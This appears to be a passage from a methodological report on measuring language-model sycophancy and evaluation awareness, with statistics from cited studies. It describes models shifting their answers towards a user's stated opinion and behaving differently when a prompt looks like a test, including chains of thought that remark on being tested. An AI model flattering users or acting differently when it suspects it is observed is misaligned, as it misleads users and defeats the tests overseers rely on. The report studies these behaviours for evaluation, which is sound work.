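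The paper also varied the user's stated expertise between beginner, intermediate and advanced, which changed the agreement rate by at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. The models thus seem to respond much more to the user's opinion than to the user's stated expertise, although shifts in opposite directions on different questions could cancel out in these rates.

Many studies of opinions count the individual answers that change. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), for example, reports the share of correct answers that become incorrect once the user states a belief. If answers are sampled, this share, like the mismatch rate in the first section, can be large even when the belief has no effect. The paper also reports the change in overall accuracy, which would be zero on average if the belief had no effect.

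The number of answers per prompt limits what these studies can show:

- *Check My Work?* (2025) put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to several models under five conditions, with suggestions from the user in some of them. The total of about 350,000 answers suggests that each model answered each prompt once.
- *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares chat websites with the interfaces that companies offer to programmers. It sent each prompt three times through the websites, but only once under each condition through the programmers' interfaces.

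One answer per prompt is too few to distinguish sampling noise from a real shift for any particular pair, but many questions together can still give a precise estimate of the average shift. With 14,042 questions, the margin of error for the difference between two rates is at most about ±1.2 percentage points.

Another difficulty is that a user's opinion may contain information. If a user is fairly sure about something on which the model has no information, it can be reasonable for the model's answer to move some way towards the user's. *BASIL* (2025) therefore compares three versions of a prompt: one without an opinion, one with the user's opinion, and one in which an unspecified third party holds the same opinion. The difference between the model's answers to the last two versions is a better measure of flattery than the total shift between the first two. For the Great Wall question, a specification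 could list the last two versions as paired prompts.

### Making a prompt look like a test

Safety tests are useful only if a model behaves in a similar way when people really use it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave a DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. The hypothetical version is meant to look more like a test. The model's answers fell into four classes:

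| Answer | Real | Hypothetical |
|---|---|---|
| Clear refusal | 16.5% | 10.7% |
| Soft refusal | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Compliance | 11.2% | 11.4% |
| Ambiguous | 72.1% | 77.6% |

The plug-in estimate of the TV is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × (0.058 + 0.001 + 0.002 + 0.055) = 0.058. With this many answers, two identical distributions would give an estimate of about 0.013 on average.

To put a confidence interval around the estimate, suppose that each column summarises 2,587 independent answers, one per prompt. The TV is at least as large as the gap in clear refusals. That gap has a standard error of

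√(0.165 × 0.835/2,587 + 0.107 × 0.893/2,587) = 0.0095,

so the lower limit is 0.058 − 1.96 × 0.0095 = 0.039. The confidence bound from the section on sample sizes gives an upper limit of 0.058 + √(ln 40/2,587) = 0.096. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of error, so the 95% interval for the TV runs from about 0.04 to 0.10.

The model would therefore fail a tolerance of 0.03, but the data are insufficient to tell whether it meets 0.05. The interval describes answers pooled over all tasks, where opposite shifts cancel out, so the average TV for individual pairs could be larger. The broad "ambiguous" class may hide further differences.

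Nayan and colleagues also tested 35 models on harmful requests, using another language model to judge whether each answer complied. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when the prompt described the situation as real, and 13.2% when it mentioned that a grader would assess the response. Both additions reduced compliance, but the two resulting rates differed by only one percentage point.

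Averages over models can hide large individual effects. Describing a request as hypothetical raised compliance by 30.1 points for one Qwen2 model, and the "real" or "graded" versions lowered it by up to 44.3 points for others. Of the 140 model-framing combinations, 21 showed a significant effect. Only one showed a significant effect when a keyword list replaced the judge, so the measured gap depends strongly on how the tester labels the answers. The 19,775 judged answers include 113 for each combination of model and prompt version, too few to reliably detect a five-point change in a single model.

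A reasoning model may also suggest, unprompted, that it is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) examines chains of thought in which a model remarks that someone may be testing its capabilities. The experimenters kept or cut that remark and sampled the rest of the answer many times. Among continuations that didn't mention testing again, the model refused in 44.9% of the 8,974 with the remark and 32.9% of the 5,606 without it.

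This gap of 0.12 is far larger than sampling error, but the remark may not have caused all of it. When the remark was cut, the model sometimes brought up testing again, and 54.0% of those continuations ended in refusal. Leaving them out lowers the refusal rate measured without the remark, which makes the gap look larger. The paper concludes that a clean test would have to suppress thoughts about testing throughout the answer.

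### Changing the model to narrow the gap

A developer can try to make a model more consistent by training it on paired prompts. To show that this works, the developer has to measure the gap before and after training on pairs that the training didn't use. Suppose training reduces the rise in "agree" for the Great Wall prompts from 0.20 to 0.05 and leaves the rate for the plain question at 0.10. Measuring that improvement to within 0.05 takes about 800 answers to each prompt from each version of the model.

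*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) has a suitable design for testing a related method, pruning, which removes selected parts of a network. It uses one group of phrasings of the user's opinion to choose what to remove, and three other groups to test whether the effect carries over. The phrasings range from stating a belief to asking "Are you sure?" after the model has answered. If the same phrasings were used for both steps, a model could learn to ignore one familiar sentence and still follow the same opinion in other words.

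More general changes to a model can narrow or widen the gap between wordings. Faghih and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under others. The averages below compare this share before and after three kinds of change. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many subjects:

| Change | Questions | Share before | Share after |
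|---|---|---|---|
| Next larger model in the same family | GSM8K | 28% | 17% |
| Next larger model in the same family | MMLU | 39% | 34% |
| Reasoning switched on | TruthfulQA | 56% | 56% |
| Reasoning switched on | MMLU | 35% | 49% |
| Automatically optimised instructions | GSM8K | 37% | 40% |

Larger models were more consistent. Reasoning made the Qwen3 models much less consistent on MMLU, although their average accuracy there fell by only three points. These figures come from one greedy answer per wording, so they include some noise from the serving software. When Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K run unchanged for four models, 1.2% to 2.3% of the results changed.
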